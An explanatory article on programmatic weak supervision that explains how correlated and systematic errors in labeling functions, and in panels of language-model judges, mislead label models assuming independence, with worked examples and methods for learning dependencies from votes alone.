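# Correlated and systematic errors in labeling functions, and why trained models reproduce them

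## How do labeling functions become training labels, and then a model?

Programmatic weak supervision trains a classifier without hand-labeled training data. People write short rules that guess an example's label, a statistical model combines the guesses, and an ordinary classifier learns from the combined labels. The method is attractive because hand labeling is expensive. Deep networks often need tens of thousands of labeled examples, and only trained experts can label medical images or scientific papers. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) set out the general method, and *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) presented the first complete system for it. Across two deployments and four public datasets, Snorkel's reported performance came within an average of 3.60% of that achieved with large hand-labeled training sets. Researchers still use the method. *SALUS*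 (2026) applies it to finding wrong reference answers in benchmarks for turning questions into database queries, and *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) generates the rules automatically.

The effect of the rules' mistakes depends largely on how those mistakes are distributed. Rules that repeat one another can outvote better evidence, and if rules are wrong on the same kind of example, the classifier can learn to be wrong there too. Both problems are easiest to see by following a few votes through the pipeline.

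### A table of votes

A labeling function is a short program that takes one example and either votes for a label or abstains. Many are keyword or pattern searches, but *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) also includes lookups in a knowledge base, the outputs of existing models and the answers of individual crowd workers.

One example is the task of telling positive restaurant reviews from negative ones. In *Denoising Multi-Source Weak Supervision for Neural Text Classification*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2020) used eight such sources on Yelp reviews, including keyword rules about the writer's mood, the service, and the place in general. In a simplified version, Mood votes +1 on "pleased" and −1 on "annoyed", Service votes +1 on "friendly" and −1 on "rude", and General votes +1 on "great" and −1 on "awful". Each abstains with a 0 when it finds neither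 of its words. The votes form the label matrix, with one row per example and one column per function. The pleased-husband review below paraphrases one that Ren and colleagues discuss; the others are invented.

| Review | Mood | Service | General | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband was pleased, staff friendly, calamari greasy, an awful meal | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Friendly staff and great noodles | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
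| Oh great, a forty-minute wait. How friendly of them | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Rude waiter, awful soup | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cold soup, and the bill was wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The pipeline has no access to the last column. Real label matrices have the same kinds of gaps and unreliable votes. *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a varied benchmark collection, lists five functions for the IMDb film reviews. On average, a function votes on 23.60% of the reviews and is right 69.88% of the time, and 87.58% of the reviews get at least one vote.

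### The label model

The label model turns each row of votes into one probability. Its simplest version assumes conditional independence, meaning that given the true label, one function's vote carries no information about another's. Ratner and colleagues began with this version in 2016. They also assumed that positive and negative examples are equally common, that each function votes at its own fixed rate regardless of the true label, and that each function's votes are correct with a fixed probability *a*, its accuracy.

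Under those assumptions the probabilities of the separate votes simply multiply. Start from even odds that a review is positive. A vote of +1 from a function of accuracy *a* multiplies the odds by *a*/(1−*a*), and a vote of −1 divides them by the same amount. An abstention leaves the odds alone, because the function is as likely to abstain on a positive review as on a negative one. Taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

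log-odds that the review is positive = sum over the functions of (vote × log(*a*/(1−*a*)))

So the weight of a function's vote is log(*a*/(1−*a*)), using natural logarithms. A function that is right half the time gets weight 0, one that is right 73% of the time gets about 1, and one that is right 90% of the time gets about 2.2. When all the functions are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the weighted vote is a plain majority vote. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule for combining the votes makes fewer errors if the accuracies are known, the two labels are equally likely and the voters are independent. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Berend and Kontorovich build on that result and remark that only the independence assumption is truly restrictive, since the balance of labels is easy to estimate. The same weights appear in *Beyond Majority Voting*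 (2025), which is about pooling answers from several language models.

For the pleased-husband review, suppose that Mood and Service are each right 70% of the time and General 90%. Mood's and Service's +1 votes each multiply the odds that the review is positive by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and General's −1 divides them by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds are then (7/3 × 7/3)/9 = 49/81, so the probability that the review is positive is 49/(49+81), about 0.38. The weighted sum of the votes is 0.85 + 0.85 − 2.20 = −0.50. The weighted vote correctly favors negative, with a probability of 62%, whereas a majority vote would have labeled the review positive, two to one.

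The label comes out negative only because General's accuracy is high enough. If its accuracy were 80%, the same review would come out 58% positive. Ren and colleagues use a different method, in which a neural network scores the reliability of each rule. On the original review, their method also favored the lone negative vote, with scores of 0.107 for each of the two positive rules and 0.248 for the negative one.

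The functions' accuracies can be estimated without true labels, from how often the functions agree. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) rescales each accuracy *a* to 2*a*−1, which runs from −1 to 1, and shows that, for two conditionally independent functions, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their rescaled accuracies. Three functions therefore give three equations in three unknowns. In the example, Mood and Service would agree on 58% of the reviews on which both vote, and General would agree with each of them on 66%. The differences are 0.16, 0.32 and 0.32, so the rescaled accuracies are either 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which correspond to accuracies of 70%, 70% and 90%, or the same three numbers with their signs reversed. Choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that the functions are better than chance on the whole.

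The original 2016 method instead searches for the accuracies that make the observed label matrix most probable, but it also uses only the votes. Both methods treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, so if two functions agree because one repeats the other, a model that assumes independence may overestimate their accuracy. Some methods keep this assumption, while others explicitly model dependencies, according to *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025).

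### The end model

The end model is the classifier people want to use, such as a logistic regression or a fine-tuned language model. Its input is the review text, not the votes, and it is trained to minimize the expected loss under the label model's probabilities. For the pleased-husband review, that is 0.38 times the loss if the review were positive plus 0.62 times the loss if it were negative. A doubtful label therefore affects the classifier less than a near-certain one. Reviews with no votes, like the one about cold soup, have a probability of exactly 0.5, and practitioners usually leave them out of training. Zhang and colleagues argue from the WRENCH results for using them, with training methods that can exploit unlabeled text.

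Papers often report an end model's F1 or ROC-AUC as well as its accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's positive calls that are right, and recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds. It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and suits tasks in which positives are rare. If 5 sentences in 100 state the relation of interest, a classifier that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but has an F1 of zero. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Papers usually report differences in either measure in points, where one point is 0.01.

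The label model already yields labels, but the labeling functions give it no information about a review that contains none of their keywords. A classifier that reads whole reviews learns that "cold" and "wrong" appear in reviews the functions mark as negative, and it can apply that association to reviews without a keyword. Ratner and colleagues give a biomedical example in the Snorkel paper, where the task is to decide whether a sentence reports that a chemical caused a disease. None of their 33 labeling functions voted on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration," but a deep network trained on Snorkel's probabilistic labels correctly identified it as a causal report.

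This is good evidence that an end model can generalize to examples its labeling functions do not cover. It doesn't show that an end model corrects wrong votes, because no function voted on that sentence. Where functions do vote wrongly, the end model's predictions depend on which errors it copies and which it averages out.

The theory behind the early optimism has a similar limit. In 2016 Ratner and colleagues proved that, with a fixed set of functions, the end model's error falls as unlabeled examples accumulate at the same rate as it would with labeled ones. The theorem requires that the label model describe the votes correctly. It also requires that, given the votes, the true label be independent of the features the end model reads. (This is a separate assumption from the independence of the functions from one another.)

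The condition on features is false for reviews like the noodle review and the forty-minute-wait review. They have identical votes, so the label model must give them the same probability of being positive: 7/3 × 9 = 21 to 1, or about 95%. But one of them is a complaint, and the words "forty-minute wait" suggest which one. If the condition held exactly, the text would also carry no information about the label when every function abstains, which the magnesium sentence seems to contradict. *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) still relies on the condition for its own error bound.

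### Dependent functions and shared blind spots

A dependency is a statistical link between labeling functions that remains once the true label is fixed. Users create dependencies without trying. In the Snorkel paper, Ratner and colleagues describe people writing several variants of one search pattern, running similar rules on the raw text and on a version with words reduced to their dictionary forms, or drawing on overlapping databases. Rühling Cachay and colleagues wrote functions for film reviews that each searched for one word or a pair of words, and the functions for "best" and "great" were strongly linked.

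The other problem is where the errors fall. Survey researchers have long divided the gap between a recorded answer and the truth into a random part and a systematic part. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies this distinction to human labeling and criticises existing approaches for often treating labeling errors as random. An error is random if nothing in the example predicts it, and systematic if it recurs on a recognisable kind of example. Keyword functions are deterministic programs, so "random" here can only mean that their mistakes follow no pattern a classifier could learn. If a typo turns "displeased" into "pleased", Mood gets that review wrong, but the next such typo could be in any review. Sarcasm, by contrast, causes systematic errors: Service and General are both wrong on the forty-minute-wait review, and they will be wrong on the next one like it. A kind of example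 that several or all of the functions get wrong together is a shared blind spot, and here the label model is 95% certain of the wrong label.

Functions can depend on one another without sharing a blind spot. In an example from Rühling Cachay and colleagues, one function votes positive on "worth" and another votes negative on "not worth". Both vote on any review containing "not worth", but in opposite directions, so they are strongly dependent and never both wrong. Two near-copies of Mood would be wrong on the same misprinted reviews, but those reviews have nothing else in common.

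Errors can also be systematic when the functions are conditionally independent. Suppose that unhappy diners write politely, so that all three functions are right on 95% of positive reviews but only 65% of negative ones, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. Once the true label is known, one vote doesn't help predict another, so conditional independence holds exactly. Yet if the two labels are equally common, seven in eight errors fall on negative reviews. More commonly, the functions seldom vote on the same example. In WRENCH's text-message spam data, the average function votes on 0.72% of messages and overlaps with at least one other function on 0.29%. Dozens of such functions could be wrong about the same kind of message, and few rows of the label matrix would contain the overlapping votes needed to detect it.

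The two problems often occur together. Sarcastic negative reviews draw a +1 from both Service and General, so sarcasm links the votes. Modelling that link solves only one of the problems. A label model that counts Service and General as one vote will give the forty-minute-wait review a less confident label, but that vote is still positive.

Zhang and colleagues measured the two properties separately when they built WRENCH. They generated keyword functions from labeled YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, then selected three sets: the most accurate functions, those most correlated with each other given the true label, and those whose accuracy varied most across clusters of examples. The label models performed about the same with the most accurate functions, but their performance differed widely with the correlated functions and with the unevenly accurate ones. The measure of uneven accuracy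 is computed for one function at a time, so it shows whether a function has weak spots but not whether other functions share them.

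## What goes wrong when dependent labeling functions are treated as independent?

The simplest label model, still a common default, multiplies the odds from each vote as if every vote were new evidence. The original system modelled pairs of dependent functions, but according to its documentation, the later Snorkel library's label model assumes conditional independence.

Treating dependent labeling functions as independent makes the label model give repeated evidence too much weight when it combines votes, even if its estimate of every function's accuracy is exactly right. It also makes those estimates wrong, because the model counts agreement between near-copies as evidence that they are accurate.

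### Where dependencies come from

Dependencies between labeling functions most obviously come from similar search patterns and overlapping knowledge bases. Bach, He and colleagues (2017) describe several more sources in *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data*. Developers build new rules from existing ones. In a task about chemicals that cause diseases, one function looked for a chemical, a word beginning with "induc" and a disease, and another required that pattern plus an entry in a database of known chemical-disease pairs. The looser function therefore votes whenever the stricter one does. Developers also tighten or relax an old rule and keep both versions.

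Some dependencies come from the tools. With Snorkel, a user can turn one knowledge base into hundreds of functions with a single line of code. In a disease-tagging project that Bach and colleagues studied, most of the 233 functions checked whether a phrase belonged to some branch of the same disease ontology. Dependencies also arise when several people write functions for the same task. Ratner and colleagues pooled all 125 functions that participants in a user study had written for one task, and expected many to be redundant because the participants had worked separately.

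Users could declare these links by hand, but Ratner and colleagues found that this fails because non-experts find dependencies hard to specify, the links change whenever someone edits a function, and they vary with the data. Two patterns may rarely match the same sentences in one corpus but constantly do so in another. The problem predates labeling functions. In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015), Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues warned that methods for combining classifiers without labels usually assumed conditional independence, that real classifiers often violate this assumption, and that the results can then be severely sub-optimal.

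### Counting the same evidence twice

A labeling function known to be exactly 80% accurate gives its label odds of 4 to 1. If three identical copies vote, the independence model multiplies their odds to get 64 to 1, or 98.5% confidence. The extra copies add no information, so the correct confidence is still 80%.

Copies can also outvote better evidence. Suppose three copies of a function that is right 80% of the time vote for one label, and two other functions, each right 85% of the time and independent of everything else, vote for the opposite label. A model that assumes independence multiplies the copies' odds of 4 to 1 into 64 to 1. The other two functions each give odds of 17 to 3, or about 32 to 1 together. The model therefore weighs 64 against 32 and gives the copies' label a probability of about 67%. If the copies are counted once, the odds are 4 against 32, and the probability is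 about 11%.

A near-copy of one labeling function is enough to change the label of the pleased-husband review. With Mood and Service at 70% and General at 90%, the model gave the review a 38% probability of being positive and so correctly labeled it negative. If we add a version of Mood that looks for the same words in their dictionary form, it votes +1 here because Mood does. The model multiplies the odds by another 7/3, which raises the probability to 59% and changes the label to positive, although the new vote adds no information about the review.

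Double counting affects the end model even when it doesn't change which label is most likely, because the model trains on the probability. If the copies are wrong about an example, a correctly weighted 80% label still gives the true class 20% of the weight in the training loss. Double counting raises the label to 98.5%, which leaves the true class only 1.5% of the weight.

The independence model can also give a vote too little weight when functions are dependent but not redundant. Developers sometimes write a narrow function to correct a broad one, as with the "worth" and "not worth" functions for film reviews. Suppose "worth" is right 90% of the time overall and "not worth" 80%. On a review containing "not worth", the model combines 9 to 1 odds for positive with 4 to 1 odds for negative and labels the review positive with 69% confidence. But every review that contains "not worth" also contains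 "worth", so the "worth" vote adds no information there, and the review is 80% likely to be negative.

Exact copies are an extreme case, and most real labeling functions overlap only partly. The best recent measurements of partial dependence come from panels of language models used as judges. Each judge labels an item or picks the better of two answers, so a panel is in effect a small set of labeling functions that rarely abstain. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people, and counted the most common human label as correct. Kohli then simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns as the real ones at each of three levels of difficulty, but erred independently. A majority vote of the simulated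 judges was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for its best single member.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors were independent, they would have been right on 99.99%. Some of this shortfall could come from ambiguous sentences, where the most common human label is only a preference. But the judges' errors were still strongly correlated on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and shared difficulty, as Kohli measured it, explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

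A standard formula from survey statistics turns the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

This gives *n* when ρ = 0 and 1 for identical copies (ρ = 1). For Kohli's panel, it gives 2.2 effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language-model judges to check synthetic labels for online shopping, reports 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of model and prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured ten judges built from five small open models, and also three leading models, each from a different company.

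| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Using different suppliers did not help much. Across all six leading models in that study, Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. The supplier mattered more in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

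The effective number of votes describes variance, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In their data, the three leading models had 1.4 effective votes and a majority accuracy of 93.3%, while a mixed panel of eleven had 3.8 effective votes and a majority accuracy of 91.5%. The number does show how far a raw vote count exaggerates certainty. For one category of questions, they compared answers known to be better with answers known to be worse, in samples of 100 pairs. A test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, while a test that treated each pair as a single observation found one in 52%.

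### Estimating accuracy from copies that agree

In a real project, the accuracies have to be estimated from the votes, and copies distort the estimates. For example, the three-function method of Fu and colleagues uses how often two functions agree to calculate the product of their rescaled accuracies. Suppose the three functions are Mood, a copy of Mood, and General, and all three vote on every review. Mood and its copy always agree, so the method calculates their product as 1. Each agrees with General on 66% of the reviews, so each of those products is 0.32. The only solution in which the functions beat chance gives Mood and its copy rescaled accuracies of 1 and General 0.32. In plain accuracies, the method estimates 100% for Mood, which is actually 70% accurate, and 66% for General, which is actually 90% accurate.

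Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme case in the Snorkel paper. Ten functions vote on every example. Five always agree with each other and are right half the time, which makes them worthless. The other five are conditionally independent given the true label and are right 99% of the time. Under the independence model, the maximum likelihood estimate (the set of accuracies that makes the observed votes most probable) is 100% for the worthless functions and 50% for the accurate ones.

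They state the result without deriving it, but a short calculation (not theirs) shows where it comes from. An outcome of probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits to write down, so the most probable explanation of the label matrix is the one that encodes it in the fewest bits. One possible explanation treats the five copies' shared vote as the true label, and the other uses the actual label.

| What counts as the true label | Bits for the label | Bits for the five copies | Bits for the five 99% functions | Total per example |
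|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copies' shared vote | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6.0 |
| The real label | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 6.4 |

Suppose five labeling functions are each 99% accurate and five others are copies that all cast the same random vote. If an independence model treats the shared vote as the label, the copies take no additional bits because they always match it, but the accurate functions look like coin flips and take one bit each, for a total of 5 bits per example. If the model treats the real label as the label, the accurate functions take only 0.08 bits each, but the copies take one bit each because the model can't represent that they always agree. That total is 5.4 bits, so the wrong explanation fits better by 0.4 bits.

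More data doesn't help, because the false explanation's advantage grows to about 4,000 bits over 10,000 examples, making it overwhelmingly more probable than the true one under the model. A model that recorded the five functions as copies would encode their vote once, and encoding the real label would then take only 2.4 bits.

The example looks contrived, with half the functions identical. In fact it takes that many copies only because the good functions are so good. With four copies instead of five, the real label would cost 5.4 bits and beat the shared vote, which would still cost 6.0. But replace the five 99% functions with five independent functions at 70%, a more ordinary figure, and two identical coin-flipping functions suffice. The true accuracies then cost about 6.9 bits per example, against 6.0 for treating the pair's vote as the truth. (This again assumes that every function votes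 on every example, which real keyword functions rarely do.)

Bach and colleagues produced the same effect with real functions. They took the 33 functions from the chemical-disease task and added copies of a function that voted at random. As they added more copies, the independence model's estimate of the copies' accuracy rose. When they ran an algorithm that finds dependencies from the votes before fitting the label model, the model treated the copies as linked, and the copies no longer outvoted the real functions.

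They also saw this happen by accident. In one collaborator's project, every function that examined the words of a sentence had a counterpart that examined their dictionary forms. The words and their dictionary forms were often the same, and the extra functions significantly degraded the results. Learning the dependencies undid much of the damage. Bach and colleagues give no figures for this project, so we can't tell from it how large such losses usually are, but it shows that competent developers can double their functions without noticing the effect on the label model.

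The loss in Kohli's panel of judges was much smaller, probably because all nine judges were dependent on one another to some degree, with no tight block of copies that could take the place of the true label. Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method, a 1979 procedure meant to improve on majority voting by estimating each voter's error rates from the votes alone. It assumes conditional independence. The method scored 70.7% on the sentence pairs, against 72.0% for a plain majority vote, and 89.5% on a different reasoning task, against 88.7%.

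### Correct accuracies and the opposite label

A few trusted labels can reveal each function's real accuracy, but they don't correct the errors that come from treating dependent functions as independent. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case in which every judge's individual behavior is known exactly and the independence model still returns the wrong label with near certainty.

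They describe the judges with an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets whose parts influence their neighbours. Each judge votes 1 or 0, and for each true label *y*:

log-probability of the votes = constant(*y*) + sum over judges of *h*ⱼ(*y*) × voteⱼ + sum over pairs of *W*ⱼₖ(*y*) × voteⱼ × voteₖ

The number *h*ⱼ is judge *j*'s own tendency to vote 1. *W*ⱼₖ applies only when judges *j* and *k* both vote 1, and it is positive if they tend to vote 1 together and negative if they tend not to. If every *W* is zero, the judges are conditionally independent.

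Subtracting the formula for *y* = 0 from the formula for *y* = 1 gives the score used to label an item. If the *W* values are the same for both labels, the pair terms cancel, leaving a constant plus a weighted sum of the votes. The best possible rule is then still a weighted vote, even though the labeling functions are dependent, but the weights are no longer the ones that each function's own accuracy would suggest. For example, a weighted vote handles exact copies correctly if the copies' weights add up to the weight of one function.

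In the three-judge example, judges 1 and 3 tend to vote alike and judge 2 tends to differ from them, whatever the true label. The two labels are equally common. On one item, judge 1 votes 0 and judges 2 and 3 vote 1. The true model gives a 3.8% probability that the label is 1. The independence model gives 96.8%, even though it uses the correct rate at which each judge votes 1 under each label.

| Contribution to the log-odds of label 1 | Assuming independence | True model |
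|---|---|---|
| Starting value | +5.28 | +5.17 |
| Judge 1 votes 1 | −3.32 | −0.26 |
| Judge 2 votes 1 | +3.08 | −2.13 |
| Judge 3 votes 1 | −4.95 | −6.27 |
| Total for the votes 0, 1, 1 | +3.41 | −3.23 |

A vote of 1 from judge 2 is good evidence for label 1 on its own, but in this example judge 3 also votes 1, which turns judge 2's vote into evidence for label 0. Judge 2 votes 1 on 38% of the items whose label is 1 and on only 3% of the others. Judges 2 and 3 almost never both vote 1, and when they do, the true label is about 28 times as likely to be 0 as 1.

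The example shows that such a reversal can happen, but it gives little evidence of how often it does. Judges 1 and 3 vote against the truth most of the time, which would be odd in a real panel, and the pattern 0, 1, 1 occurs on about one item in 400. Across all eight possible vote patterns, the independence model errs on 16.2% of items and the best rule on 13.8%. This loss of 2.4 percentage points is small compared with the change from 4% to 97% on a single item.

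Matters are different when the dependencies change with the true label. The pair terms no longer cancel, and the best rule includes products of votes, which makes it quadratic instead of linear. Sarcasm creates exactly this sort of dependency, because it misleads Service and General together on negative reviews and has no counterpart on positive ones. Let each function be right on 80% of the positive reviews, independently. On negative reviews let each also be right 80% of the time, but with the errors mostly shared, so that both are wrong on 18%, only Service on 2% and only General on 2%. The odds that a review is positive are then:

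| Votes of Service and General | Assuming independence | With the shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both +1 | 16 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| One +1, one −1 | even | 8 to 1 |
| Both −1 | 1 to 16 | about 1 to 20 |

A split vote is now stronger evidence of a positive review than two positive votes, since a negative review hardly ever splits the two functions. If only one review in five is positive, the odds of a positive review shrink by a factor of four, and the correct label is positive for a split vote and negative for a unanimous one, even if both votes are positive. No weighted vote can produce these labels, because the scores of the two split patterns add up to the same total as the scores of the two unanimous patterns. The split patterns therefore cannot both score above the cutoff while the unanimous patterns both score below it.

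### More judges, and better ones

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that adding more judges does not always solve the problem, even if each is better than chance. Their theorem concerns a panel whose votes are weakly correlated when the true label is 0, but so strongly correlated when it is 1 that the panel as a whole leans toward one label or the other, more often the correct one.

The following example meets the theorem's conditions. When the label is 0, about 70% of a large panel of judges votes 0. When the label is 1, 95% of the panel votes 1 on 70% of the items, and 95% votes 0 on the other 30%. Each judge is right on 70% of the items labeled 0 and 68% of those labeled 1. The independence model labels an item 0, with extreme confidence, whenever 95% of the panel votes 0, even though all such items are labeled 1. If the two labels are equally common, its error rate approaches 15% as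 the panel grows. The best rule's error rate approaches zero, because only items labeled 1 produce a 95% majority, so the rule answers 1 whenever about 95% of the panel agrees on either label.

This result makes a strong case against assuming independence but a weaker case for what to use instead. The theorem assumes we already know that near-unanimous votes indicate label 1, and Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not yet cover the algorithm they use to fit the model to real votes. They also prove that the gap can persist when the votes all depend on one unobserved factor, a latent confounder.

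They then tested the approach on real data from six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models judged whether a Wikipedia passage answers a question (about 3,000 items), whether an online comment is toxic (4,000) and whether a news summary is factually correct (1,100). The researchers fitted each method to the votes without true labels and averaged its test accuracy over 20 random trials. The table gives the accuracies with all six judges and the most data.

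| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same dependencies for both labels | Ising, dependencies differ by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The full Ising model beat the independent weighted vote by 7 or 8 points on every task. On relevance and toxicity, most of the gain came from correcting the weights, since the model with the same dependencies for both labels gained 6 and 5 points. On summaries, the products of votes mattered more. The comparison probably overstates the Ising models' advantage somewhat, because the researchers tuned each method's settings by hand and the more complicated model has more settings to tune. But tuning alone seems unlikely to explain a gain of at least 7 points on three unrelated tasks.

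Kohli had been more pessimistic, arguing that no weighting scheme could get three votes' worth of information from a panel worth about two. Neither Dawid-Skene nor weighting the judges by their measured accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they come from different judges and tasks. But Kohli's argument relies on treating dependence only as lost information, and the Ising examples show that a pattern of dependence can be evidence about the label. Kohli also tested a weighting that uses the correlations, with erratic results. It closed 20.6% of the gap on a benchmark of paired answers but did worse than a majority vote on the other reasoning task, even though Kohli had used true labels to help set its weights.

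## How can dependencies be learned without true labels?

With true labels, dependencies can be found mostly by counting. Among examples with the same true label, two functions are dependent if they agree more often than their accuracies predict. Without true labels, it is hard to tell whether two functions agree because both are accurate or because one repeats the other.

Suppose four functions label restaurant reviews: Mood, Service, General and a variant of Mood that looks for dictionary forms. General is right on 90% of reviews and the other three on 70%. For simplicity, suppose also that every function votes on every review, the two labels are equally common, and each function errs equally often on both. Service and General agree on 66% of reviews, the rate expected from their accuracies alone. Mood and its variant agree on 90%, although two independent functions with their accuracy would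 agree on only 58%. The 32-point gap reflects the dependency between them. But calculating this gap requires the accuracies, which without labels must be estimated from the agreement rates.

### Predicting each vote from the others

Bach and colleagues were the first to learn the dependencies of a label model from the votes alone. Bach and colleagues describe each example with a list of factors, which are simple quantities computed from the votes and the unknown label. Each factor has a weight, and the probability of a set of votes and a label is proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum. They use three main types:

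- The accuracy factor is the label times a function's vote, so it is +1 if the vote is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the function abstains.
- The correlation factor is 1 if two functions give the same output and 0 otherwise.
- The conjunction factor is 1 only if two functions both vote for the true label.

An accuracy weight of 1 means that a function is right on 88% of the examples it votes on. A correlation weight of 0.25 multiplies the odds that two functions agree by 1.28. A link with a weight of zero is absent, so learning the structure means finding which links have nonzero weights.

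One approach, maximum likelihood, gives every possible link between functions a weight and searches for the weights that make the whole label matrix most probable. With 100 functions that can each output +1, −1 or 0, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible rows of votes, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so the calculation has to rely on random sampling. Bach and colleagues instead measure how well the model predicts each function's vote from the other functions' votes on the same example, a quantity called a pseudolikelihood. For each function, this involves only six cases per example, three possible outputs times two possible labels, so a computer can sum over the unknown label exactly.

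On the pleased-husband review, Mood votes +1 and General votes −1. If Mood and its variant aren't linked, these two votes help predict the variant's vote only through the label. Given those votes, the odds of a positive review are 7 to 27, or 21%, so the variant should vote +1 with probability 0.21 × 0.7 + 0.79 × 0.3, about 38%. On reviews with these two votes, the variant actually votes +1 about 85% of the time. A positive weight on the link between Mood and its variant would explain the difference. It could also be explained by both Mood functions being almost always right, and only the rest of the label matrix can provide evidence against that.

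For each function in turn, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It passes through the examples ten times. On each example, it computes the expected value of every factor twice, once from the other functions' votes alone and once with this function's vote included. It then adjusts each weight in proportion to the difference.
2. Every ten examples, it moves every weight toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. This is the L1 penalty, and it removes links for which the evidence is weak.
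3. At the end, it keeps the links whose weight is larger in size than a threshold ε, which also sets the strength of the penalty.

Bach and colleagues prove how many unlabeled examples suffice to recover exactly the right links with probability 1 − δ when the only factors are accuracies and correlations:

examples ≥ (64*n* / *c*²κ²) × log(4*n*/δ)

Here *n* is the number of functions, κ is the size of the smallest nonzero weight, and *c* measures how much a function's own vote adds to what the other votes already reveal about the weights. The number of examples required grows as *n* log *n*, while the number of possible pairs grows as *n*². Weaker links take more examples to detect, and halving κ quadruples the number required. In simulations, the method needed fewer examples than the theorem requires for its guarantee. With one link per function, about 4,800 examples were enough for 25 functions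 and about 6,900 for 100.

The pseudolikelihood method is also much faster than maximum likelihood. With 100 functions, it took 15 seconds, while estimating all possible correlations by maximum likelihood took over 40 minutes. In simulations with 25 to 100 functions and 10,000 examples, Bach and colleagues found that it was about 100 times faster and selected a quarter as many spurious links. They had tuned both methods to miss as few real links as possible, because fitting the label model afterwards can reduce the weight of a spurious link but cannot add a missing one.

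The penalty is reasonable only if few pairs of labeling functions are dependent. That was true of the disease-tagging project, where the method selected 315 pairs among 233 functions, about 1% of those possible. But for 12 functions that read the polarity of electronic parts from data sheets, it selected 32 of 66 pairs.

The 2017 model also handles abstentions poorly. It has no factor for how often a function votes, so without links between functions, it implies that each one abstains on at most a third of the examples. Real keyword functions abstain on most examples, and the correlation factor counts two abstentions as agreement. Two functions that rarely vote could therefore look dependent because both usually abstain. Snorkel's label model adds the missing factor.

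The method treats the true label as a hidden two-valued variable that influences every function. The proof requires that the functions contain enough signal to estimate that variable better than chance. The problem is still not convex, so a search can settle on a solution that is only locally best, and the proof applies only to a region of weights where the label estimates are already fairly good. The calculation also does not ensure that the hidden variable is the true label. If the shared vote of a block of functions that copy one another predicts the votes better than the true label does, the best-fitting hidden variable is that shared vote.

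### Choosing how many links to keep

The result depends heavily on ε. If ε is too high, the method finds no links and the label model assumes independence again. If ε is too low, the method finds too many links, so the label model overfits and takes much longer to fit. Tuning ε against a labeled development set would require refitting the label model for every candidate value.

In the Snorkel paper, Ratner and colleagues give a rule that takes less computation and uses only the votes. They run the structure learner at many values of ε and count the links it selects at each. As ε falls, the count usually rises slowly at first and then sharply. They choose the "elbow" where the sharp rise begins, defined as the point whose count differs most from its neighbors'. Because the rule does not use a label model, one search before any other tuning is enough.

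They tested it on the 125 functions pooled from their user study, in which participants wrote rules for finding married couples in news articles (the Spouses task). The search over 25 values of ε took 14 minutes and selected 0.08. At that value the label model took 8 minutes to fit, compared with 57 minutes at ε = 0.02, and scored 56.6 F1, within one point of the best score at any setting. The best label model built from a single participant's functions scored 50.0 F1.

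On the chemical-disease task, lowering ε helped until the model began to overfit, and the elbow came early enough to avoid most of the overfitting. Setting ε at the elbow raised F1 by only 0.7 points. The evidence for this rule is these two tasks and one simulation. The rule assumes that real links are few and that many spurious ones appear at once as ε falls, so it may fail for a set like the polarity functions, where nearly half the pairs appeared dependent. It also provides no check on whether the selected links are real.

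### Reading dependencies from source code

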